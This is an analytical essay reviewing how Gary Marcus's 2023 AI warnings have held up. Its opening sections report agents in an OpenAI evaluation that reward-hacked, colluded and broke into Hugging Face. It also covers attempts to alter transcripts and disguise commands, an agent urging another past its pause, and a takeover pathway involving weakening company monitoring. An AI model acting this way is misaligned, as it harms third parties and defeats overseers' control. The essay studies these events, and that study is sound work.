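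Marcus wanted developers to make determinism their central mission, noting that no search engine or route planner had ever unexpectedly hacked a website. Determinism is probably the wrong word for what he wants, because a computer virus can do the same thing whenever conditions are the same and still be dangerous. Search engines and route planners are safe in this respect mainly because they can do so little, which supports his point about access more than his point about LLMs. OpenAI attributes much of the agents' behavior to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI's example is a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. That program was not an LLM, so replacing LLMs would not by itself solve the problem.

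**Negligent experiments.** In *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) puts most of the blame on OpenAI. He argues that the company built a hacking system, which then hacked. An LLM produced an odd but rational plan, and a conventional program carried it out. He cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI of a possible "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were "unsurprised" when one happened.

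In September, after Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction, Newport specified four features of the dangerous kind of system in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*: the agents have hacking tools, their LLM has lost its guardrails, few checks limit what they may do, and they run for long periods without supervision. Millions of programmers use agents without these features, and Newport noted that OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of records of such use without finding a high-severity incident. The next day, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) compared OpenAI's tests to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate in the hope that one would finish the course before it crashed. Newport doubts that the companies can build superintelligence, but he thinks believing in it makes them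 careless. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk."

OpenAI's scan is good evidence that ordinary agents seldom cause serious trouble, but it covers too few cases to rule out daily incidents if agents are widely used. If OpenAI checked 10 million records and missed nothing, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 3 million. If people ran agents 100 million times a day, that rate would still allow up to 30 serious incidents daily. The scan also depends on OpenAI's ability to recognize an incident, and the company took weeks to understand the message board.

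*Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (Newport, 2026) is less convincing when it explains the "swarm" as a way to manage long prompts, in which one program hands parts of its task to others. Many products work like that, but METR found that OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents, most of which had different tasks. OpenAI suspects that the agents had generalized from other training in which it let agents work together.

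In the same essay, Newport warned against taking the agents' written reasoning as proof of malice. Studies have found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and models may imitate science fiction about rogue AI. Marcus (2026) shares this concern. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, he quoted the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who argued that attributing feelings and desires to the agents distracts people from OpenAI's lax precautions. The doubts about the written reasoning are a good reason to be cautious about METR's account of the agents' motives, which relies partly on it. They don't cast doubt on the break-in itself or on the messages that helped the agents carry it out.

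In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between security experts and safety advocates, though they see the break-in mainly as a security failure. They agree with the security experts that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They also accept that alignment failed, but they think alignment alone cannot prevent such incidents. They think companies would do more good by spending extra money on control, meaning measures that limit what an agent can do regardless of its goals.

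Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think controlling AI is a solved problem, or just a matter of applying 30-year-old security methods. They want more research, practical tools and changes in how companies are run, and they think companies should be liable for what their agents do. They are asking for more than they did in "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they said that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

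Kapoor and Narayanan also admitted several mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The second admission matters because their earlier argument relied on companies limiting AI's access out of self-interest. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities could be, and therefore how quickly it might improve at hacking in particular. But they still reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They consider hacking a specific and urgent danger because agents can do it on their own, and they want governments and companies to prepare separately for each of the other dangers, such as biological weapons.

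Safety advocates see the agents' behavior as early evidence of misalignment, and think it matters more than the weak security that allowed it to do harm. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Six months earlier, a typical known case of reward hacking had involved one agent cheating on one test. In this attack, hundreds of agents cooperated for days, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Compared with the earlier cases, Cotra felt that this was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

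The 50 percent is an impression not based on any scale, but Cotra did describe the remaining steps. Agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gradually gain control of its research. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027, and considered the rest plausible.

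Advocates also doubt that better containment will be enough. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz argued that companies have to fix the way they train their models and that nobody knows how to do that. OpenAI's findings partly support this. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and communicated without permission, and the training reinforced some of the probing.

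### What the readings predict

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable machines with too much access (Marcus) | More incidents wherever companies give LLM agents open-ended access, including in released products | Years of wide access without serious incidents, although agents still run on LLMs |
| Negligent experiments (Newport) | Disruptive hacks from reckless tests, but few serious incidents with ordinary agents | A serious incident with a supervised, restricted agent |
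| Mainly a security failure (Kapoor and Narayanan) | Fewer incidents where companies invest enough in control, and visible warnings before serious harm | An agent that defeats strong, well-run controls, or great harm without warning |
| Early evidence of misalignment (Cotra) | Larger and better-hidden incidents as models improve | More capable models that keep within limits even where security is weak |

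A second break-in at a careless company would fit all four readings, so the number of incidents does less to show which is right than where they happen. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, attribute attacks on Australian and US government websites to badly designed experiments with unreleased models. This fits Newport's account better than Marcus's. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) compares released agents to cars with defective brakes and calls for their recall, which would not have stopped OpenAI's test. He can reply that released agents use the same kind of technology and that their guardrails sometimes fail, but that is a prediction about products based mostly on what happened in laboratories.

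MacCarthy and Beier also explain why the security reading and the misalignment reading overlap. The agents' cheating would have been harmless if OpenAI had kept them off the internet, and weak containment would have mattered much less if the agents had not tried to get out. MacCarthy and Beier think a sufficiently powerful future model might escape from the best sandbox anyone can now build, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies invest in it.

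Much depends on whether the agents were unable to hide what they did or weren't trying to. Kapoor and Narayanan describe them as "incompetent at hiding their traces" and are reassured that such behavior became public before it did serious harm. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been much sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. Greenblatt's summary has evidence for both views. Agents tried to alter the transcripts of their past actions and, as far as the investigators could see, failed. They did disguise some commands as others, but only in small tests that were easy to notice, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

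The agents' clumsiness is less reassuring given OpenAI's timeline. They left thousands of messages on the company's own systems, but OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until July 20. Warnings help only if somebody recognizes them in time, so on this point the incident counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism, even if they are right about the agents.

### Does "unreliable" still describe such agents?

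These agents were capable enough to pursue a goal for days, divide the work and get into systems that professionals had tried to secure. They were also unreliable, because they did all this on the basis of a mistake about the scorer. That fits Marcus's picture of machines that are brilliant at some moments and baffling at others. Marcus (2026) dismissed "powerful" as a vague word in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, published in November, and said that what mattered was whether people could control the models and had let them roam the internet. He wrote that, smart or not, the models lacked the common sense to refrain from harm.

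But "misaligned" describes the agent more exactly than "unreliable", because unreliability means failure that users cannot predict, and this failure was fairly predictable. It was concentrated in tasks that no model had solved, it grew out of habits that had become more common during training, and OpenAI's staff reportedly expected something like it. An agent that tends to cheat when it has a very hard task, plenty of time and little supervision has a systematic fault.

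The choice of word affects the remedy. Suppose three agents must all approve an action, and each wrongly approves a forbidden one 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, 1 forbidden action in 1,000 gets through. If a shared fault causes them to make the same errors, 1 in 10 does. OpenAI describes an agent that recognized it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, so adding more agents of the same kind would have been a poor safeguard.

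Rabanser and colleagues already separate reliability from capability, but after the Hugging Face incident it also makes sense to report separately how often an agent finishes its task and how often it breaks a rule to do so. An agent could finish tasks more often while also breaking rules more often, and a single reliability score might not show this.

Marcus can accept all this and keep most of his position. He already calls the AI he wants to pause "incorrigible", meaning that people cannot trust or align it. But he would have to drop the suggestion that the agents' intelligence is irrelevant, since less skillful agents with the same tendency to cheat would have done less damage.

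People who think the agents were far from AGI can treat the break-in as a counterexample to the premise that only systems close to AGI are dangerous enough to need urgent law. Safety advocates can instead keep the premise and take the incident as a sign that AGI is near. Opponents of new law can point out that the damage was small. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours replies that the damage might have been far greater if the agents had chosen a more important target, such as a bank or hospital, with weaker security. That argument doesn't require smarter agents, so Marcus can use it too.

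## How the warnings and the forecasts of 2023 have held up

In May 2023 Marcus told the Senate that unreliable AI was already doing harm and would do more, and that AGI was not close. The warnings have held up better for harms to individuals than to elections. Most experts still put AGI decades away, but AI has already done things that many skeptics expected to take much longer.

### Elections

Marcus expected people to use AI to sway elections. The 2024 elections were a good test, because more than half the world's population took part in one that year. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, people used AI to fake events less than researchers had expected.

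In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case of AI use in the 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive voters. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his voice to read out what he typed. For each of the other 39, they estimated that something similar would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

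AI made some fakes cheaper. In January 2024, a robocall using an AI copy of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. A human impersonator would have cost more, but the difference was trivial compared with the $6 million fine for the call. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reaching people is harder than making a lie, and that those who believe the lie mostly agreed with it already. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* describes a similar finding by the Alan Turing Institute, which counted only 27 viral pieces of AI content during that year's European elections.

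These counts include only what journalists and researchers noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were judging their own forecast. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* objected that there was too little data to say AI had made no difference.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by sampling posts instead of collecting scandals. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts made on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. It flagged 5.9 percent of the images as AI-generated. In a check on 1,220 images, the detector caught 77.9 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the real pictures. Adjusting for those error rates puts the true share, *p*, at about 6.6 percent, since 0.779*p*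 + 0.008(1 − *p*) = 0.059.

The fakes made up 7.9 percent of the images on X but drew only 0.5 percent of the views, so the average fake got about a sixteenth as many views as the average image. Politically harmful fakes drew 0.1 percent of views. Realistic fabricated pictures were less common but got more views than most other kinds of fake.

By the 2026 US midterms, AI content was a normal part of campaigning. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) found that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) studied 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025 and found that AI content rose significantly and that campaigns seldom disclosed it. Nearly half the states now ban deceptive AI content in elections or require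 a label. Candidates in those states did not produce measurably less AI content overall, though there was a modest difference in federal races. This is only weak evidence that the laws fail, because most of them cover "materially deceptive" content and the study counted all AI content.

After the midterms, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements had not worked. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. His win is weak evidence that the deepfakes had no effect, because he might have won by more without them.

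Marcus was right that people would use AI in elections, but the warning that it would sway those elections looks overstated so far. There are still no measurements to test two related warnings, one about people dismissing genuine recordings as fake and the other about fabricated news. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 false stories in real news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*), but nobody can count the operations that OpenAI missed.

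Chatbots can also mislead many voters by accident, even if they are fairly accurate, and this is closer to Marcus's main argument. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes tests in which chatbots generally gave correct answers about when, where and how to vote 92 to 95 percent of the time, and less often in Spanish. It also cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults, about 21 million people, had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about how to vote, between 1 and 2 million would have got a wrong answer. Many of the 21 million surely asked about something else, and a wrong answer does harm only if the voter acts on it.

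### Persuasion

Experiments give more support to Marcus's worry that chatbots could change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 percent, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. Making the model bigger or giving it personal details about the listener mattered less. The most persuasive models included many factual claims in their answers, and the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

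Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters before real elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. The effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points.

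Marcus said in 2024 that AI lends itself to misinformation because it is bad at facts. The British experiment suggests a different problem, that training a model to persuade people may make it less accurate. Developers would still have an incentive to train for persuasion even if their models knew more facts.

The people in these experiments had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, which few voters do by choice. This warning was early, because although the effect is real, there is little sign yet that it has changed an election. The experiments also tested models instructed to persuade, but Marcus was just as worried about unintended drift in opinion, which is much harder to measure.

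### Self-harm and invented citations

The warning about people in distress has held up best. In 2023 Marcus could cite one suicide in which a chatbot seemed to have played a part. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let the case proceed in May 2025, and the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November.

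A lawsuit is an allegation, and even a proven case would not show how common such cases are. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. But with this many people, even rare bad answers will reach some who are vulnerable. OpenAI said its updated model behaved as intended 91 percent of the time on a set of difficult self-harm conversations, up from 77 percent.

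McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot. ChatGPT and Claude handled the least and most dangerous questions much as clinicians would, but were inconsistent on those in between. A parent who tried a few obvious questions would have missed this unreliability and concluded that the chatbot was safe.

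Marcus also told the senators about a chatbot that had cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Five weeks later a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025 a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 rulings around the world about AI-invented material. The database includes only what judges caught and wrote about, so it can't show what share of filings contain such material.

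In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17 and 33 percent of the time. They tested 2024 versions, and newer ones are probably better.

The court cases are evidence against Altman's claim at the hearing, in reply to Marcus, that users are sophisticated and know where the mistakes are likely to be. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, and looking up a case takes minutes. If hundreds of them still didn't check, there is little reason to expect a teenager or a worried patient to do so.

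### Fraud and hacking

The warning that criminals would use AI for fraud was right, but no one has yet measured how much fraud AI has added. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to thieves after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses to internet crime in 2024, a third more than the year before, but did not say how much of that involved AI.

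The best evidence about phishing is a small experiment reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), in which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people. Of those who got a message that AI had researched and written, 54 percent clicked the link. Messages by human experts did equally well, but using AI avoids the cost of paying a skilled person. Ordinary spam got 12 percent.

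Events have gone further beyond the testimony in hacking than in any other area. In 2023 Marcus was afraid of Auto-GPT, which was clumsy. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, and that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few attacks succeeded, although Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July 2026, and no human had ordered it.

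The strongest measurement is from the UK's AI Security Institute. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break all the way into the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built Zero Energy, a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that building it took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

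According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Constantin notes that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

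Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the reasons for caution. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion within 15 hours, and members of the public can't simply use the released version to attack a bank.

Even with those caveats, "unreliable" does not describe the model's performance. It succeeded 12 times in a row, which would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening if its true success rate on this network were below 78 percent. A thief can make money even with an agent that works one time in 10,000, and this one rarely failed. Marcus was right to fear giving AI access to the internet, but he was warning about mediocre AI, and very capable AI is the larger danger in hacking.

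### What AI can and cannot do now

Marcus told the senators that the AI of 2023 reasoned poorly and could not really plan. Both claims were fair at the time, but they are no longer true of the best systems of late 2026, at least in mathematics, programming and hacking.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 articles with new mathematical results, which took its models an average of three hours each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the October results but expected some once people understood the ideas.

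Some skeptics have conceded. In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt mocked claims that AI would soon be better than people at everything, starting a discussion that led to a wager on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded.

Marcus thought OpenAI had disclosed too little about the October results. He suspected that the system's success might depend on Lean, the software that checks the proofs, and on artificial training data. If so, the system might be useless wherever a computer can't check the answer. This is a reasonable doubt about AGI, but it doesn't reduce the concern about hacking, because success there is also easy to check.

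The Remote Labor Index is one of the best measures of AI performance on work that a computer can't check. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who created it, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and had human judges decide whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

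Within about a year, skeptics could no longer cite the 2.5 percent figure as proof that AI could not do real work. But in the newer results, the best agent still falls short on nearly 59 percent of projects, and two other leading models fall short on almost 80 percent. The projects also have a written brief and a definite end, which many jobs don't have. An employer who handed over the whole job would still need someone to check the work and redo more than half of it.

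The claim that AI's abilities are uneven still has good support. The same generation of models can prove theorems that mathematicians could not prove for over a century, but fail at ordinary commercial work. Chatbots still make things up. In tests in 2026, Ahmed and his colleagues found that most chatbots could not recognize AI-generated pictures, sound or video, even those they had made themselves.

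The claim that LLMs alone will never reach AGI has been neither confirmed nor refuted. The systems that did the mathematics worked with a symbolic proof checker, and Marcus can fairly call that the kind of hybrid he recommends. But many people concluded from his writing that progress would soon stall, and it has not.

### Marcus's record as a forecaster

Marcus is more willing than most critics to put dates and money on his views.

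| Date | What Marcus said or offered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* | Wrong as a forecast of what such systems would be able to do |
| May 2023 | In 20 years people would laugh at the AI of 2023 | Largely true already |
| April 2024 | Offered Elon Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Musk did not respond, and Marcus would have won |
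| December 2024 | Bet that AI would manage fewer than 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Undecided |
| Early 2025 | No single system would solve more than 4 of those tasks by the end of 2025 | Right, by his own count |
| September 2025 | The chances of AGI by 2027 were remote | Undecided |

He had also tried to bet Musk when *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's view of AI's future. The forecast for 2025 comes from the collection *2025 in AI predictions*.

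The December 2024 bet is the most informative, because it has written terms and a panel of judges. Marcus made it with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. Four are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game in a few hours. Others need an expert, such as writing a legal brief with no invented cases or 10,000 lines of code with no bugs. The hardest include producing Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries.

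If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needed to be at least 91 percent sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile, while Marcus needed only a 9 percent chance. According to the announcement, readers should not infer from these odds that Marcus lacked confidence.

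In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning his bet with Miles Brundage (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). They also gave a 96 percent chance that AI would meet more than two of Marcus's earlier challenges before 2030.

On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. That was already a strict reading, and after November it is hard to defend for the tenth task, which is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The amended terms suggest that the judges may want to see this done for 20 papers from different fields. A checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone doesn't meet that test, but a system that can write one is probably not far from meeting it.

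Marcus could still win easily. Brundage loses if AI fails at only the books, the screenplays and one other task, even if it has by then made Nobel-caliber discoveries on its own. Both men agreed that succeeding at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of AGI. But an AI that succeeded at seven would still worry people who fear what AI can do, so a win for Marcus would be little evidence of how dangerous AI is.

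Marcus gives no date of his own for AGI. In the same September post, he seriously doubted Musk's newest prediction, that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He also cited weak US productivity figures as a sign that AI had barely affected the economy. Most of his successful forecasts are that some executive's boldest claim will not come true on time. Such forecasts are useful when newspapers repeat these claims without checking them, but they are fairly easy to get right, and they gave little warning of what AI did in 2026.

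### What other forecasters expect

Marcus's rough guess in 2023 was that AGI might take 50 years, until about 2073. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90 percent of the useful tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

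The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, said 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Compared with these forecasts, Marcus's guess was somewhat late but not eccentric, while Kokotajlo's short timelines look unusual.

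But the panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed.

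Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. The result favors Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he found that his own forecasts had also underestimated progress.

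Forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a popular coding benchmark on which they expected a score near 90 percent by the end of 2025, but the best models reached only about 80. Someone who underestimated benchmark scores could also still be right to doubt near-term AGI, if high scores turn out to mean less for real work than people assume. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that every group of experts has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts is very reliable. But forecasters have mostly expected progress to be slower than it was, which is a reason to take the earlier part of the panel's range more seriously than its median.

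### What this does to the case for regulation

Marcus's original argument gets weaker as AI makes fewer mistakes, but more slowly than one might expect. If a company halves its error rate while its number of users doubles, it harms as many people as before. Progress is also uneven. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which doesn't include deciding what a chatbot should say to a suicidal 16-year-old. Legal research might become dependable years before such conversations do. For now, the lawsuits and the invented citations are good evidence that the audits, recall powers and liability Marcus asked for are needed.

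The evidence on elections supports his case less. It is hard to justify emergency measures on the grounds that deepfakes are deciding elections, though a legislator can still want labels on AI-generated advertisements because voters deserve honesty.

The argument from unreliability no longer applies to hacking. A reviewer checking GPT-6.2 Astra for errors on Zero Energy would have seen it succeed every time. The concern is what the model can do, and one capable attacker with access to a version without safeguards would be enough to cause harm. Altman's 2023 test for licensing, which is based on a model's capabilities, fits this risk better than Marcus's, which is based on how many people use it.

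A skeptic can accept this argument from capability without changing any forecast, because OpenAI's models broke into Zero Energy in 2026 and the date AGI arrives, whether 2030 or 2073, doesn't change that. But a skeptic can no longer say that the AI to worry about is mediocre.

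## What long timelines do to the argument from existential risk

AI can be good enough at hacking to be dangerous without being close to AGI. But most arguments that AI could kill everyone concern systems far more capable than any that exist in 2026. People who think AGI is far off can largely ignore those arguments for the next few years, but not for the rest of the century.

### Two reasons for a low p(doom)

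A person can have a low p(doom) because AGI is probably far off, or because AGI probably wouldn't kill everyone whenever it came. The chance of disaster by a given year is roughly a product:

chance of disaster ≈ chance that AGI arrives by then × chance that it causes a disaster if it arrives

Suppose, for illustration, that a skeptic and a believer agree that AGI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster soon after it arrived. The skeptic gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. The believer gives it 60 and 95 percent. The skeptic would then estimate the risk of disaster at 1 percent by 2030 and 9 percent by 2100, and the believer would estimate it at 6 and 9.5 percent. Doubting that AGI is near greatly lowers the estimated risk for this decade but hardly changes the estimate for this century.

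Someone could be as sure as the believer that AGI is coming but think it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. That person would put the risk by 2100 at about 0.1 percent, roughly a hundredth of the skeptic's estimate. Dismissing the danger altogether therefore requires a reason to think that AGI would be safe, or at least survivable.

Some arguments that AI poses an existential risk already allow for long timelines. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, perhaps by killing everyone. He thinks the pace of progress suggests that AI capable of this is possible by then, and that commercial incentives and the difficulty of coordination will lead somebody to build it. Even Marcus's rough guess of 2073 is more than 25 years before Dung's deadline.

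### What the extra time is worth

Long timelines might also make AGI less dangerous when it comes, because researchers would have longer to learn how to control it. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if AGI arrives by 2030 but 5 percent if it arrives later. The skeptic would then put the total risk by 2100 at 5 percent, with 1 percent from early arrival and 4 percent from late arrival (0.8 × 5). The believer would put it at 7.75 percent.

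| Illustrative figures | Skeptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 90% | 95% |
| Disaster by 2030, at a 10% risk | 1% | 6% |
| Disaster by 2100, if the risk stays at 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
| Disaster by 2100, if the risk halves after 2030 | 5% | 7.75% |
| Disaster by 2100, if the risk doubles after 2030 | 17% | 13% |

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tried to estimate how quickly preparation lowers the risk, guessing that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that each year of alignment research would reduce that by about 1 percentage point. At that rate, the risk would be 42 percent for a superintelligence built in 2030, 22 percent for one built in 2050, and zero by 2072. If both guesses were right, alignment research would have eliminated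 the risk just before Marcus's date for AGI.

McAleese called these estimates very uncertain, and Marcus has a particular reason not to rely on them. Alignment research becomes more useful as people learn what kind of system superintelligence will be, and Marcus thinks it won't be an LLM. If somebody invented the decisive method in 2068 and used it to build AGI in 2073, researchers would have had 47 years' notice but only 5 years to study the right kind of machine.

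A long wait for AGI could even raise the risk. Chips keep getting cheaper, so the later AGI becomes possible, the more groups will be able to afford it, and McAleese worries that some of them will have no money for a safety team. If this doubled the risk from AGI that arrives late, the risk over the century would be higher on the skeptic's timeline than on the believer's, as the last row of the table shows. A rise from 10 percent to a little over 11 would be enough to make it higher.

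Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might help prevent. McAleese borrowed estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30. Adding other dangerous new technologies, except AI, brings the total to about 8 percent. That averages less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so by these figures a year of alignment research reduces existential risk by more than ten times as much as a year of delay adds. McAleese was more cautious, because a single invention could bring much of the non-AI risk at once.

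### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument for existential risk before assessing its critics. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. An AI with a badly specified goal would have reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. It would therefore resist people who tried to correct it or shut it down. If it had by then made itself far more capable than humans, it would probably succeed.

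An AI would not have to hate anyone to cause an existential catastrophe. McAleese mentions a danger described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI builds so many mines and power plants that the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this reasoning furthest in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, their conclusion applies to any group anywhere that builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques." The conclusion specifies no date, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away can still agree with it.

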